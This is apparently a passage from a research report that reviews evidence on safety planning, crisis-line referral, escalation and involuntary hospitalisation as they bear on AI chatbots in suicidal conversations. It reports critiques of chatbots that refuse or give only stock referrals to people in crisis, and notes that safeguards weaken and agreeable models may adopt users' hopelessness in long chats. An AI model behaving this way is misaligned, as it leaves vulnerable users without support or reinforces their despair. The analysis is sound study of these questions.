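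This is weak evidence that planning fails with teenagers. Each pooled result came from only three or four studies, the largest of which had 250 participants. Many of the programmes mixed planning with family therapy or motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons to change. The comparison groups often received other treatment, which makes a benefit harder to detect. Four of the ten studies did not report what their plans contained. Still, a company has no good grounds to assume that the adult results apply to a 15-year-old user.

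A chatbot also lacks the parental involvement that eight of these ten studies had. *Longitudinal trajectories of non-suicidal self-injury, suicidal ideation, and suicide attempts*, a study of adolescents after emergency treatment, found that parents' perception of the safety plan was associated with less self-injury, but not with fewer suicidal thoughts. It describes a safety plan as an initial way to contain a crisis and says that persistent suicidal thoughts need more treatment than a plan alone. A teenager who makes a plan with a chatbot at night will usually do so without a parent, and often no parent will ever know about it.

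### Plans made without a clinician

*ReachCare Mobile Apps for Patients Experiencing Suicidality in the Emergency Department* explains that the ED-SAFE patients filled in their plans themselves, on paper. So a plan can probably help even if no clinician helps to write it. But counsellors then phoned the patients and a family member over the following year to improve the plan and arrange treatment, so the results can't show how well a plan works without those calls.

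Boudreaux and colleagues tested their computerised version of the safety plan with 30 suicidal hospital patients. All of them produced a plan, completing an average of 5.5 of its six steps. Patients' ratings of the intensity of their suicidal thoughts fell slightly, from 5.1 to 4.5 out of 10, despite a worry that thinking about suicide alone at a screen would make the thoughts stronger. However, the study had no comparison group, so the fall may have had other causes, and a research assistant sat with the patients, so they were not really alone. The researchers also excluded people in severe emotional distress, a group that includes many of those who write to a chatbot in a crisis.

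About a quarter of the patients had trouble with the plan itself. The most common confusion was between people who could distract them (usually the third step) and people they could confide in (the fourth). A clinician would notice immediately if a patient listed a casual acquaintance as a confidant, but the program accepted it. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that their tool should save clinicians time, and did not intend it to replace clinicians.

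*Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits* (Barrigón, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) followed 78 adults who had come to two emergency departments in Madrid with suicidal thoughts or after an attempt. A psychiatrist spent 30 to 40 minutes with each patient, installing an app and completing a digital safety plan with them. Patients could then activate the plan on their phones in a crisis, and 31 did so within a year. Those 31 returned to the emergency department for suicidal behaviour at half the rate of the others.

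This does not show that the app halved the risk, because patients chose whether to activate the plan, and those who did may have been more hopeful or more willing to accept help. Patients who were back in hospital within a week also had little time to use the plan, which makes using it look protective. The statistics are doubtful too. Only 24 patients returned, too few to justify the narrow margin of error reported, and one comparison counts 415 emergency visits where another counts 69. Even if the effect is real, the study found it with a plan that a psychiatrist helped to write.

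In the Madrid study, patients used the app's last two tabs least, and Barrigón and colleagues suspect this was because of their position. One of those tabs covered making the surroundings safer. Means restriction can come sixth in a paper plan because a clinician makes sure the patient reaches it, but it should probably come earlier in an app that people use alone.

Research on digital safety plans is limited. Barrigón and colleagues cite two pilot studies in which suicidal thoughts decreased and a larger one in which users felt better able to cope, but none of the three followed people for more than three months. The University of Zurich, where Homan works, lists the role of digital formats as one of the questions its review of brief support left open.

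### Linking to a plan and writing one in the chat

A chatbot can send the user to a separate planning tool or write a safety plan with them in the conversation. Claude's crisis banner links to a digital plan from Koko, a non-profit that makes free mental health tools. According to Anthropic, the plan takes about five minutes, requires no account and is available in nine languages. Koko does not see the user's conversations with Claude. A user can fill in the plan while waiting for a crisis line to answer.

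Linking to Koko's form has advantages. Its questions stay the same regardless of the conversation, and the model can't skip a step or make up a phone number. Users can also keep private details, such as a sister's name, out of their chat history. The company can have experts check the form once, but it can't check every plan a model might write.

The main objection is that five minutes is very short. Clinicians usually take 20 to 45 minutes, and spend much of that time hearing about the last crisis and testing whether each step would work. A person filling in a form alone can write "go for a walk" and "call a friend" and finish with a generic plan. Anthropic correctly calls safety planning widely recommended, but it gives no results for Koko's tool, and trials of plans made with clinicians don't show whether the tool works.

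The banner's timing is also awkward. Anthropic advises people to make a plan when they feel a little steadier, and to contact a crisis line instead if they are in crisis, but the banner appears when the classifier detects signs of distress, which may be the worst moment to start a form. A link would often be more useful an hour later, or the next time the user mentions a bad night. Koko is separate and anonymous, so Claude presumably can't see the finished plan or remind the user of it unless they paste it into the chat.

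A model that writes the plan in the chat can do more of what a clinician does than a form can. It can ask what happened during the last crisis and what helped. If a user describes a violent boyfriend and then names him as the person to call, a form will accept the name, but a capable model can ask whether there is anyone else. It can also suggest the nearest equivalent when a step does not apply, and keep the plan in the user's own words.

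None of the studies above tested a plan written by a general-purpose chatbot, and this method has its own risks. A chatbot can easily produce suggestions, and an exhausted user may agree to all of them, making the plan look more personal than it is. O'Connor and colleagues cite early evidence that better and more personal plans are associated with less suicidal behaviour. The model should therefore ask before it suggests anything. It should also take crisis-line numbers from a verified directory and avoid listing itself as the person to talk to. The later steps are meant to bring in other people, and "talk to the chatbot" at the fourth step would leave the user as alone as before.

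Both kinds of plan can give false reassurance. In the adult studies, planning had no clear effect on suicidal thoughts, and in the jail trial, more than half of the people who made plans still had at least one suicide event within a year. Yet someone who has just finished a plan may feel that the danger has passed, and a company may treat the finished plan as the end of its responsibility. A chatbot should tell the user that the thoughts may return and that the plan is for when they do. It should also ask how the user feels now, because someone who is about to act needs emergency help first.

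The lack of follow-up is harder to fix, and it is the biggest difference between a chatbot's plan and the ones that did well in trials. A chatbot with a memory can bring up the plan when the user next writes, and an app can send reminders, but neither will detect that the person has stopped replying. Someone in the person's life might notice. Boudreaux and colleagues built their tool so that patients could email the plan to people they chose. Before the conversation ends, a chatbot could suggest that the user send the plan to someone named in it and ask them to call the next day.

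## Referral to crisis lines and professionals

The fifth step of a safety plan lists professionals and crisis lines. A helper who offers only that step is making a referral. A referral takes seconds to make, but its value depends on whether the person acts on it and on the help they receive if they do.

### From a bare number to a warm handoff

In a cold referral, the helper only gives a number. A more patient helper keeps talking afterwards, and can also prepare the person for the call by explaining what a counsellor is likely to ask, finding out whether texting would be easier, and helping them work out an opening sentence. In a warm handoff, the helper stays until the person has reached the next helper, as when a nurse dials the number, explains the situation and passes over the phone.

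A chatbot can do all of this with words alone, except the handoff. For that, the company would need an arrangement with the crisis line so that the user could start a chat with a counsellor inside the app. Without such an arrangement, the nearest equivalent is for the chatbot to keep talking with the user while they wait in the queue and ask whether anyone has answered, though it can't verify what the user says.

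Even a model that gives only a crisis number has to give the right one. The *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* includes criteria for how easily users can find crisis contacts and whether these suit their location and language. Services also change. In July 2025 the US government ended the 988 option that connected LGBTQ+ young people to specially trained counsellors (AJMC, 2026). The option was running again by 1 October 2026 (Gebbia, 2026, *AFSP Statement by Bob Gebbia, CEO, on Restoration of Specialized 988 Support*). In the meantime, a model relying on its training data could have kept referring young people to the option for months after it ended.

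### What gatekeepers learn to do first

Many suicidal people do not seek help, most often because they do not think they need it, according to research cited in *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (2022). Gatekeeper training therefore prepares the people around them, such as teachers, colleagues and clergy, to approach them first.

The best-known short course is QPR, which stands for "question, persuade, refer" and takes an hour or two. Learners practise asking directly about suicide, listening to the answer, and persuading the person to accept help. They refer the person only after this, preferably by going along or making the appointment together. Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), from the company LivingWorks, takes two days. It teaches helpers to listen to the person's reasons for dying and for living, and to agree with them on a plan for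 staying safe before connecting them to further help.

There is little evidence that such training changes what people do. Ewell Foster, Burnside and colleagues (2017), in *Identification, Response, and Referral of Suicidal Youth*, noted that few studies had examined this. *Suicide prevention training for allied health professionals within healthcare environments*, a review of several kinds of course, found 16 studies that measured skills. Seven reported an overall improvement, but it was statistically significant in only one. Some studies did find significant gains in particular skills. *Multi-modal approach to preventing suicide in schools* tested safeTALK, a shorter LivingWorks course, with British pupils. Their intention to seek help had not risen significantly immediately after the course, but it was higher at a later follow-up.

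Researchers tested ASIST more rigorously on crisis lines by randomly assigning 17 centres in the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the American network that became 988, to receive the training in one of three periods. *ASIST’s Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, reports that callers were more likely to improve during the call if their counsellor had ASIST training. Their depression, suicidal feelings and sense of being overwhelmed more often eased, and they more often gained hope.

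The trained counsellors showed no more empathy than the others and built no better rapport. They also did not ask more fully about past attempts or current plans, which both groups too often left out. They did keep callers on the phone longer, explore their reasons for living and their mixed feelings about dying, and discuss friends or relatives who might help. LivingWorks (2023), which sells the course, says a newer version fixes the weaknesses the trial exposed and predicts that it would do even better. Callers' improvement was associated with specific subjects of conversation, which a developer can train a chatbot to raise. A warm tone, which chatbots produce easily, did not distinguish the more successful group.

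### What happens during and after a call

For *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), Madelyn Gould's group at Columbia University assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American crisis centres. Their suicidality fell significantly during the call. Among the 380 who took part in a follow-up within about three weeks, hopelessness and psychological pain had continued to fall, but intent to die had not, and 43% had had suicidal thoughts since the call. The study had no control group, and suicidal crises often ease by themselves, so the calls may not have caused all of the improvement.

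In a newer study, *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers an average of 13 days after their calls. Of these, 97.7% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, either a little or a lot. Only three said it had made things worse. But 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since the call, almost the same share as in the earlier study.

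The satisfaction figures are probably too high. Counsellors chose which callers to invite and invited them only at the end of a completed call, so the study missed anyone who hung up in frustration. It also left out callers who needed emergency services. Of the 1,169 people the counsellors approached, 269 refused to let the researchers contact them, and others later declined or could not be reached.

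Gould and her colleagues also found that callers did better on every measure, including the return of suicidal thoughts, if they felt that the counsellor had connected with them, worked on their problems with them and attended to their safety. About half had received a referral to mental health services, but this was not associated with any of the outcomes. Callers who felt better may have remembered their counsellors more kindly, so the study can't show that the counsellors' manner caused the improvement. It also doesn't show that chatbots' referrals are pointless, because these callers had already reached a trained person, which is what a chatbot's referral is meant to achieve.

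People who prefer typing to calling may get somewhat less from a crisis service. Gould and colleagues report that 67% of suicidal people who used the Lifeline's online chat found it helpful, compared with nearly 98% of the callers they surveyed. About 90% of people who used Crisis Text Line, another American service, found it helpful, but that figure includes people who were not suicidal. In both typed services, nearly half of the suicidal users felt less suicidal by the end of the conversation. The surveys used different methods, which may explain part of the gap between the typed services and the phone line.

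Studies in other countries had similar results. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review that includes crisis lines in Britain, Taiwan and Lebanon, found that distress fell in all nine studies of telephone services, though the studies measured distress in different ways. Some studies define success very loosely. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 646 calls to the US Veterans Crisis Line in which 84% had a "favorable outcome", but a call could qualify just by ending in a referral.

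### Whether crisis lines prevent deaths

It is much harder to show that a crisis line saves lives. Researchers can't ethically turn away half of its callers for comparison, and they can't match anonymous callers to death records. A trial would also need to be very large. Suppose that 0.5% of callers would otherwise die by suicide within a year, and that the line reduced this to 0.4% (both rates are invented). A randomised trial would need about 70,000 callers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

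Researchers study crisis lines by comparing whole regions, or the same region before and after a line opens. A 1997 meta-analysis of 14 such studies found an overall preventive effect, although some individual results were not statistically significant. Regions and years also differ in many other ways that could affect these comparisons.

The newest study of this kind, published in JAMA in April 2026, examined suicides after the Lifeline moved to the number 988 in July 2022. It used death records going back to 1999 to project how many people would have died by suicide if earlier trends had continued. HealthDay reports that 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide between the launch and the end of 2024, 11% fewer than the projected 39,901. In the ten states where answered calls rose most, suicides in this age group were 18.2% below the projection, compared with 10.6% in the ten states where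 they rose least.

According to Fortune (2026), the fall was smaller among people over 65, who use 988 less, and the researchers saw no similar change in England. Fortune says England had no comparable line, but it had Samaritans throughout; what it lacked was a launch like that of 988. The researchers did not claim that 988 was the only cause.

The comparison between states suggests that the extra calls do not explain the whole difference between projected and actual deaths. Answered calls rose by 146% in the first group of states and by only 24% in the second, yet deaths in the second group were still well below the projection. Either something else was also reducing suicides or the projection was too high. The 7.6-percentage-point gap between the two groups is a better guide to what the extra calls may have achieved, though states that promoted 988 energetically may also have improved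 other services.

Later figures are another reason for caution about how much 988 reduces suicides. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that suicide deaths at all ages fell from 2022 to 2024 but then rose by nearly 250 in 2025, according to provisional data. Demand for 988 kept growing, and in March 2026 it was 15% higher than a year earlier (KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026)). The small rise in deaths does not refute the JAMA study, which covered younger people and ended in 2024. On balance, 988 may well have prevented some deaths among young people, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

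*Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis contact the 988 Lifeline. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* cites a 2023 survey in which 47% of Americans in serious distress had heard of 988 and 6% had used it for themselves. A chatbot could do something valuable by getting more of these people to call.

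### Whether people follow a referral

Crisis lines also make referrals, and callers often don't follow them. In another study, *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012) interviewed 376 suicidal callers about two weeks after counsellors had referred them elsewhere. Only 43.9% had followed a referral. The rate was 68.1% for referrals back to a current or former mental health provider and 14.3% for referrals to a new one.

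Some callers who did not follow the counsellor's suggestion found care on their own. Altogether, 51.9% of those with a mental health referral used a mental health service after the call. But most of them were already in treatment, and only 24.1% of callers who were not in treatment used a service. A chatbot should therefore ask whether the user already has a doctor or therapist before it suggests a new one. Over half of the callers who received a mental health referral but used no service thought the problem was not serious or that they could handle it themselves. Money was an obstacle for 41.2% of the suicidal callers in this group, and a better-worded referral would not have removed it.

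Contacting a crisis line is easier than finding a therapist, since it is usually free and needs no appointment. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether an automated message could persuade more people to contact one. The trial ran in 2017 on Koko, then a peer-support app where users posted about their troubles. Software identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis, and human moderators handled the uncertain cases. All of these people saw a list of crisis services.

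The app also asked a randomly chosen half how likely they were to use the list, and 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common objections, each with a few sentences in reply. The most common choices were "I just want to chat" (53.1%), "Don't want police called" (42.5%) and "Thoughts too intense" (30.7%). Someone who chose the police objection, for example, read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

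When the app asked again, typically about 11 hours later, 48.9% of those in the message group who replied had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% in the other group. But 59% of the participants never replied. If none of them used a service, the rates were 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person reaching help for every 23 who received the message, which is still a decent effect for a few sentences of text. However, the outcome relies on users' own reports, and the question about how likely they were to seek help may itself have had an effect. Morris was also a co-founder of Koko.

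Newer trials have been less encouraging. The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, tried a similar approach with website visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to get in touch (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*). Some received a reply to their particular objection, with quotations from counsellors and from a person who had sought help. Others received standard advice. In the first group, 33.1% clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored replies increased how likely people said they were to get in touch later, but the helpline is anonymous and could not check whether they did.

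Both Dutch figures are high for people who had just said they were unlikely to make contact. Normally, fewer than 10% of those who take the helpline's self-test go on to its contact page. The trial ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and that prompt may have mattered more than the text above it. Study volunteers may also have been more willing to click.

Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, adapted the Koko method for repeated use. For two weeks, 74 American adults with recent suicidal thoughts answered short surveys on their phones. When someone reported even fairly low suicidal intent, ResourceBot offered crisis services and replied to objections, at most once a day. It did so 221 times, to 36 people, who usually opened it and responded. In the follow-up surveys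 an hour later, none reported having used a crisis service. They most often said that they didn't think it would help or that they had handled things on their own.

The 25 participants who had called a crisis line before gave it an average of 1.12 out of 5 for helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with the 97.7% satisfaction in Gould's interviews. The two samples are biased in different ways. Gould's group interviewed people who had completed a call and agreed to talk about it, whereas Coppersmith and colleagues recruited people who were still having suicidal thoughts, and so missed people whom a call had helped permanently. Their participants are more like the people a chatbot has to persuade. When ResourceBot asked how they would rather make contact, they chose text 81 times and a phone call 19 times, so a chatbot that gives only a phone number offers the less popular option.

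### The case for referring and saying little else

A developer could reasonably decide that its chatbot should give a crisis-line number, encourage the user to call and end the discussion there. The chatbot can't verify what the user tells it or check on them the next day, and nobody holds it to a clinician's duty of care. A crisis-line counsellor is trained and supervised, and on some lines can send the police or an ambulance. The evidence that crisis lines help has many gaps, but the evidence that confiding in a general-purpose chatbot helps suicidal people is weaker.

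A fixed message is also predictable. Clinicians can review it once, and translators can put it into every language the product supports. A model writes a new reply each time, and with a million or more suicidal users a week, even very rare bad replies will reach someone.

This policy's main weakness is that most people do not follow the referral. Among Koko users who saw only the list of services, 60% of those who replied to the follow-up had not used any of them. The figure rises to 84% if the people who never replied are assumed not to have used any either. A chatbot that gives a crisis line number and then ends the conversation leaves these people with no one to talk to, sometimes minutes after they first told anyone about their suicidal thoughts.

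### The gatekeeper as a model for chatbots

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues made the most complete criticism of this policy in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (March 2026). They call the policy "avoidant design" and say that some major chatbots readily answer a question about how to feel less sad but respond to a more dangerous one with a refusal or a standard referral. They concede that this protects users from unreliable advice and prevents some deliberate misuse. But they argue that its main purpose is to limit developers' legal liability, and that a crisis is the wrong time to withhold emotional support. A teenager who opens up for the first time and gets a stock helpline message may feel dismissed and not try again.

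Their claim about motive is plausible, especially now that families have sued chatbot companies, but they offer no evidence from inside the companies. A company might also keep replies short because it doubts its own model. The claim about harm is more important and easier to test. So far it rests largely on examples like the teenager and the respondent in Ajmani's survey who grew frustrated at being told to call a crisis line.

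Kaveladze and colleagues propose the gatekeeper, or community helper, as an alternative to avoidance. They quote a 1971 description of gatekeepers' philosophy as "against formal referral as a standard operating procedure". A chatbot following this model would ask directly about risk and respond in proportion to the answer. It would stay supportive before and during a referral, and work out a realistic next step with the user, which might be a peer-support group, online counselling or help with housing rather than a crisis line. It could help a willing user write a safety plan or rehearse a call. It would also be open about its privacy practices and tell the user that trained people are more reliable than it is.

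The proposal covers adults and older adolescents and allows stricter safeguards for younger children. Under it, the chatbot should recommend emergency care to a user who needs it, even if the user objects. The user could keep talking to the chatbot if nothing better seemed available, but the conversation is meant to lead to other help.

Several of the proposal's supporters have disclosed a commercial interest in it. Microsoft Research supported the work, and seven of the 14 authors were Microsoft employees during at least part of the writing. Two more work for LivingWorks, which sells the kind of training the paper uses as its model, and another has advised Koko without pay. The paper suggests "safe harbors", which would legally protect developers whose products follow agreed guidelines on crisis support. This is consistent with its argument, since companies that feared lawsuits less might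 let their chatbots say more, but Microsoft would also benefit directly. The survey the paper cites on what users want, the one by Ajmani and colleagues, is not an independent source either, because all ten of its authors also co-wrote this paper.

A more serious difficulty is that a chatbot differs from the gatekeepers who take these courses. A teacher who has done QPR knows the pupil, can walk with them to the school counsellor, and will see them the next morning. The ASIST trial, the best evidence for the method, involved crisis-line counsellors who already had their centres' standard training. Its results justify testing the proposal in a chatbot but don't show that it will work there.

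### When the conversation becomes the problem

A gatekeeper's conversation also ends, whereas a chatbot will keep replying for as long as the user types. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A model that responds well to the first mention of suicide may respond worse after hours of messages, each of which shapes the next reply. If it tends to agree with users, it may gradually accept a hopeless account of their life that a counsellor would question.

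Long conversations can do harm even when every reply is kind. The user may feel just well enough to put off telling anyone else, and do the same the next night. Kaveladze and colleagues acknowledge this danger of emotional over-reliance. They also describe a young person whose chatbot has spent months playing a zany alien friend. A sudden switch to an authoritative helper may be jarring, but the alien persona is poorly suited to handling a crisis. They leave the problem to further design work with users and clinicians.

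The most common objection in the Koko trial, "I just want to chat", explains why a number alone so often fails. It also explains why a chatbot that is good company could keep someone from calling. A developer can reduce this second risk without ending the conversation by having the chatbot steer it toward the crisis line. The chatbot can give the number early, in case the user leaves, and then ask what they think of calling. If the user spent half an hour on hold last time, it can suggest a text service and offer to keep talking while they wait. If they fear the police, it should describe that line's actual policy, because some lines send emergency services without consent and a false reassurance could destroy the user's trust in both the chatbot and the line.

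None of the three trials tested a conversation like this. Their tools matched stock replies to stock objections. A model that can discuss a person's own bad experience might persuade more people to seek help, or might only keep them chatting. A company could find out by randomly assigning users to different styles of referral, as Koko did, and asking the next day whether they had reached anyone. It should count people who spoke to a friend or their own doctor as well as those who called a crisis line, and should not count a longer conversation as a success.

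## Calling in others without the person's consent

A referral leaves it to the person in crisis to contact the service. If they won't and seem about to attempt suicide, a helper can still call a relative or send an ambulance. This is called escalation, which means that the helper brings in someone else directly. Much of the debate about escalation is about consent, which a person can give during the crisis, give beforehand, or refuse.

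The man in the invented safety plan above has a sister, Anna, who knew about his last crisis. Suppose he contacts a helper one night. If the helper asks whether to ring Anna and he says yes, he has consented at the time. If he told the helper months ago to ring her whenever he sounded suicidal, he consented in advance, though tonight he may wish he hadn't. If he has never agreed and the helper rings Anna or the police anyway, the intervention is non-consensual.

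The line between voluntary and involuntary intervention is less clear in practice. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* counts sending emergency services as voluntary only if the person asked for them or agreed freely, without coercion. It counts everything else as involuntary, including help for someone who is medically unable to agree. A count of involuntary interventions therefore includes some that few people object to, such as sending an ambulance to someone who has lost consciousness. The counsellor records whether the caller agreed, so a count of voluntary interventions may include callers who agreed only because they thought the police would come regardless.

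### What a 988 centre does when risk seems imminent

The 988 Lifeline is a network of more than 200 independently run centres, which must all follow the same policy on escalation. The first version of that policy was a response to evidence that counsellors were doing too little. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listened to calls to American crisis centres and heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in only six cases. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases counsellors did nothing to start a rescue. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) traces the network's rules to this study. Drapeau is director of research at Vibrant Emotional Health, the non-profit that runs 988.

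988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask everyone whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. It recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text conversation, in case an attempt has already begun.

If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor explores their desire to die, their intent, their capability to act and their "buffers" (whatever protects them). Risk is imminent if the counsellor believes the person will probably kill or seriously injure themselves very soon unless somebody acts. Short-term predictions like this one produce the most false alarms. Drapeau acknowledges that two counsellors may judge the same caller differently, and that the network has not defined "very soon".

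When a counsellor judges that someone is at imminent risk, the counsellor must first try to involve the person in making themselves safer, and then look for the least invasive step that would be enough. This might be a visit from a friend or from a mobile crisis team, which usually includes mental health workers. The counsellor may send emergency services without consent only if the person can't or won't do anything to secure their own safety, or if an attempt is already in progress. In those cases, the policy requires the counsellor to request emergency services "with or without" the person's consent.

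A supervisor must be available for advice at all hours. Ideally, the supervisor approves the request before the counsellor makes it, but each centre sets its own rule. Counsellors cannot see exactly where a caller is. In rare cases they can ask a 911 dispatcher to trace the call, according to CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?*.

The centre then has to confirm that the responders reached the person, for example by staying on the line until they arrive. If the responders don't find the person, staff might contact a friend or ask the police to keep checking. A supervisor reviews every case in which the centre called in responders, including those in which the caller agreed, ideally within 72 hours. The review covers whether a less invasive approach could have worked and whether the counsellor asked about a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document in which people state how they want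 to be treated in a future crisis.

988 Lifeline (2024) justifies these interventions by its mission to prevent the suicide of the people who use it. Critics think its policy has changed too little. A revision in December 2022 dropped the term "active rescue", but Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the new version was not very different in practice.

### How often emergency services are sent

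For years, 988 has said that fewer than 2% of its calls involve emergency services. Drapeau's white paper gives the figures behind this claim. The largest set covers October 2019 to September 2023, when centres answered 1,968,317 calls and sent emergency services in 38,759 cases, or 2.0%. The caller had agreed in 16,779 of these cases and had not agreed in 16,402. In the other 5,578, responders could not find the person, and the data do not show whether they had agreed. Between 0.8% and 1.1% of all calls therefore led to a non-consensual intervention.

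These percentages are a poor guide to what will happen to a caller at imminent risk, because most callers are not. Counsellors involved emergency services without the caller's agreement in about one in four of the calls they judged to involve imminent risk. Koko told users who feared the police that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases, which could falsely reassure someone at imminent risk.

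Drapeau gives similar figures from several other data sets:

| Data | Imminent-risk calls | Emergency services sent with agreement | Sent without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight centres, 2012 | 491 | 19.1% | 24.6% |
| Centres reporting 2019–2023 | 66,209 | 25.3% | 24.8% |
| National back-up centres, 2019–2023 | 37,924 | 26.7% | 19.2% |
| 163 centres, April–September 2021 | 15,697 | 26.4% | 25.8% |
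| The same 163 centres, calls from third parties | 4,649 | 16.0% | 28.3% |

The last row covers calls that somebody else made about the person at risk. Intervention without consent is more common in these calls, probably because the person at risk is often not on the line to give consent.

The data have serious gaps. Reporting was partly voluntary, and the number of centres contributing to the largest dataset fell from 92 to 20. Centres counted imminent-risk calls and emergency responses separately, so the percentages in the table, except those from the 2012 study, rest on the assumption that every emergency response followed a call judged to involve imminent risk. Most of the calls came before the line adopted the number 988 in July 2022.

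Averages also hide large differences between centres. In a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent emergency services in 0.5% of calls and another in 8.5%. The second may have had more callers in acute danger, or its counsellors may have been quicker to call for help. If the difference is due to the counsellors, a person's chance of a police visit depends partly on which centre answers.

The white paper appears to be the most detailed public count so far, but it does not show how many responses involved the police rather than paramedics alone, or what happened to the people afterwards. CBS News reported in 2024 that the federal agency overseeing 988 planned to have states report how often a contact resulted in police being sent. Vibrant was also planning a study to refine the definition of imminent risk, and Drapeau expected it to take a couple of years.

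A rate of about 1% still affects many people. The network routed more than 400,000 calls in July 2024. If centres answered all of them and the earlier rates still applied, counsellors would have sent emergency services without consent between 3,300 and 4,500 times that month. Fear of this may also deter people from calling. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% worried that calling 988 would bring the police and 40% that they would be forced into hospital. CBS News, citing the same poll, put both figures at about one in five, so it is uncertain how common these fears are.

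### Whether rescue and hospital save lives

Rescue is easiest to defend when a suicide attempt is already under way. The helper does not have to predict whether the person will make an attempt, it may soon be too late to save them, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Drapeau told CBS News that someone injured in an attempt needs a medical response, and doubted that 988 could end involuntary interventions completely.

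In the 2012 study, about 100 of the calls involved an attempt in progress. Counsellors persuaded 30.3% of these callers to accept emergency services and sent them to 47.5% without their cooperation. With another 10.1%, they reduced the danger enough that they didn't need to send anyone. Some of the people they sent help to would probably have died without it. Nobody knows how many, because a randomised trial would be unethical.

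When the person has not yet acted, the benefit depends more on what happens after the responders arrive. They often take the person to an emergency department, where a doctor decides whether to admit them to a psychiatric hospital. Admission keeps the person under supervision for a few days, and many suicidal crises ease in that time. But according to *Beyond risk*, a 2025 article about hospital care for suicidal people, the suicide rate in the first three months after discharge is about 100 times the global average, and about 200 times for patients admitted because of suicidal thoughts or an attempt.

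These figures do not show that hospitals cause suicide, because patients admitted for being suicidal were already at much higher risk than the average person. Many also abruptly lose the structure of the ward, go home to the problems that led to the crisis, and may wait weeks for an outpatient appointment. A fair test has to compare similar patients who were and were not admitted.

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone there may be a danger to themselves or others because of mental illness, an emergency doctor can have them held in hospital for up to five days. Each case goes to the next available doctor, so it is largely chance whether a patient sees one who admits nearly everybody or one who is more reluctant. Doctors at the low end admitted 64%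 of the people they assessed, and those at the high end admitted 93%. Comparing their patients is therefore similar to a randomised trial.

The basic calculation divides the difference in outcomes between the two groups of patients by the difference in their admission rates. One group's doctors admitted 93% of patients and the other's admitted 64%, a difference of 29 percentage points, or 0.29 as a proportion. If the death rate were 0.29 percentage points higher in the first group (an invented figure), admission would have raised the risk of death by 0.29 ÷ 0.29, or 1 percentage point. Emanuel and colleagues got the same answer with a fuller version of this method.

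Their result applies only to patients whom some doctors would admit and others would not. These patients made up about 43% of the people assessed, according to Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a summary by the same researchers. Without admission, 1.1% of them would have died by suicide or a drug-related death within three months. Admission raised this by 1 percentage point, and raised the share charged with a violent crime by 2.6 percentage points, from 3.3%.

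Lost income and housing may be part of the explanation. More than half of the people assessed had worked in the previous year, and admission lowered the earnings of the judgement-call patients. It also led more of them to use homeless shelters for the first time in at least a year. They were not noticeably more likely to take their medication or attend outpatient care after leaving hospital, so they gained little lasting treatment to offset these losses.

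This is the best evidence yet that involuntary admission can do harm, but it is preliminary and comes from one county. Some of the drug-related deaths were probably accidental, and some of the patients had been admitted as a danger to other people rather than to themselves. The method also works only if doctors who admit more patients do not differ in other ways that affect their patients' survival. The data don't include the day of release, so the researchers could not test whether longer stays were better or worse. Above all, the study can't measure how admission affects patients whom every doctor would admit, who may benefit most.

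Allegheny County DHS (2025), the department responsible for these services, accepted that the system "does not always produce the outcomes we intend" and called for new models of care. Welle is the department's chief data scientist, so it had little to gain from an unfavourable result.

*Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a 2026 review, describes a study of US veterans by Ross and colleagues that suggests hospital admission helps some suicidal patients but not others. Among patients who had attempted suicide in the past day, those admitted were significantly less likely to attempt suicide again in the year after discharge. There was no such reduction among patients who had only suicidal thoughts or whose attempt was two to seven days old. These are averages, and the effect varied widely, with some patients apparently better off in hospital and others worse off. The study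 used past records rather than random assignment, so the admitted patients may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways.

Other research on hospital care in general is inconclusive. Emanuel and colleagues cite a Californian study of emergency patients who had harmed themselves, which found no clear evidence that admission reduced suicide risk. Studies of whole populations conflict. According to *Psychiatric inpatient bed capacity and suicide mortality in Sweden*, a Danish and a Swedish study found that suicides increased after psychiatric hospitals closed beds, two Finnish studies did not, and a study in Hong Kong found no overall connection between the number of beds and suicide.

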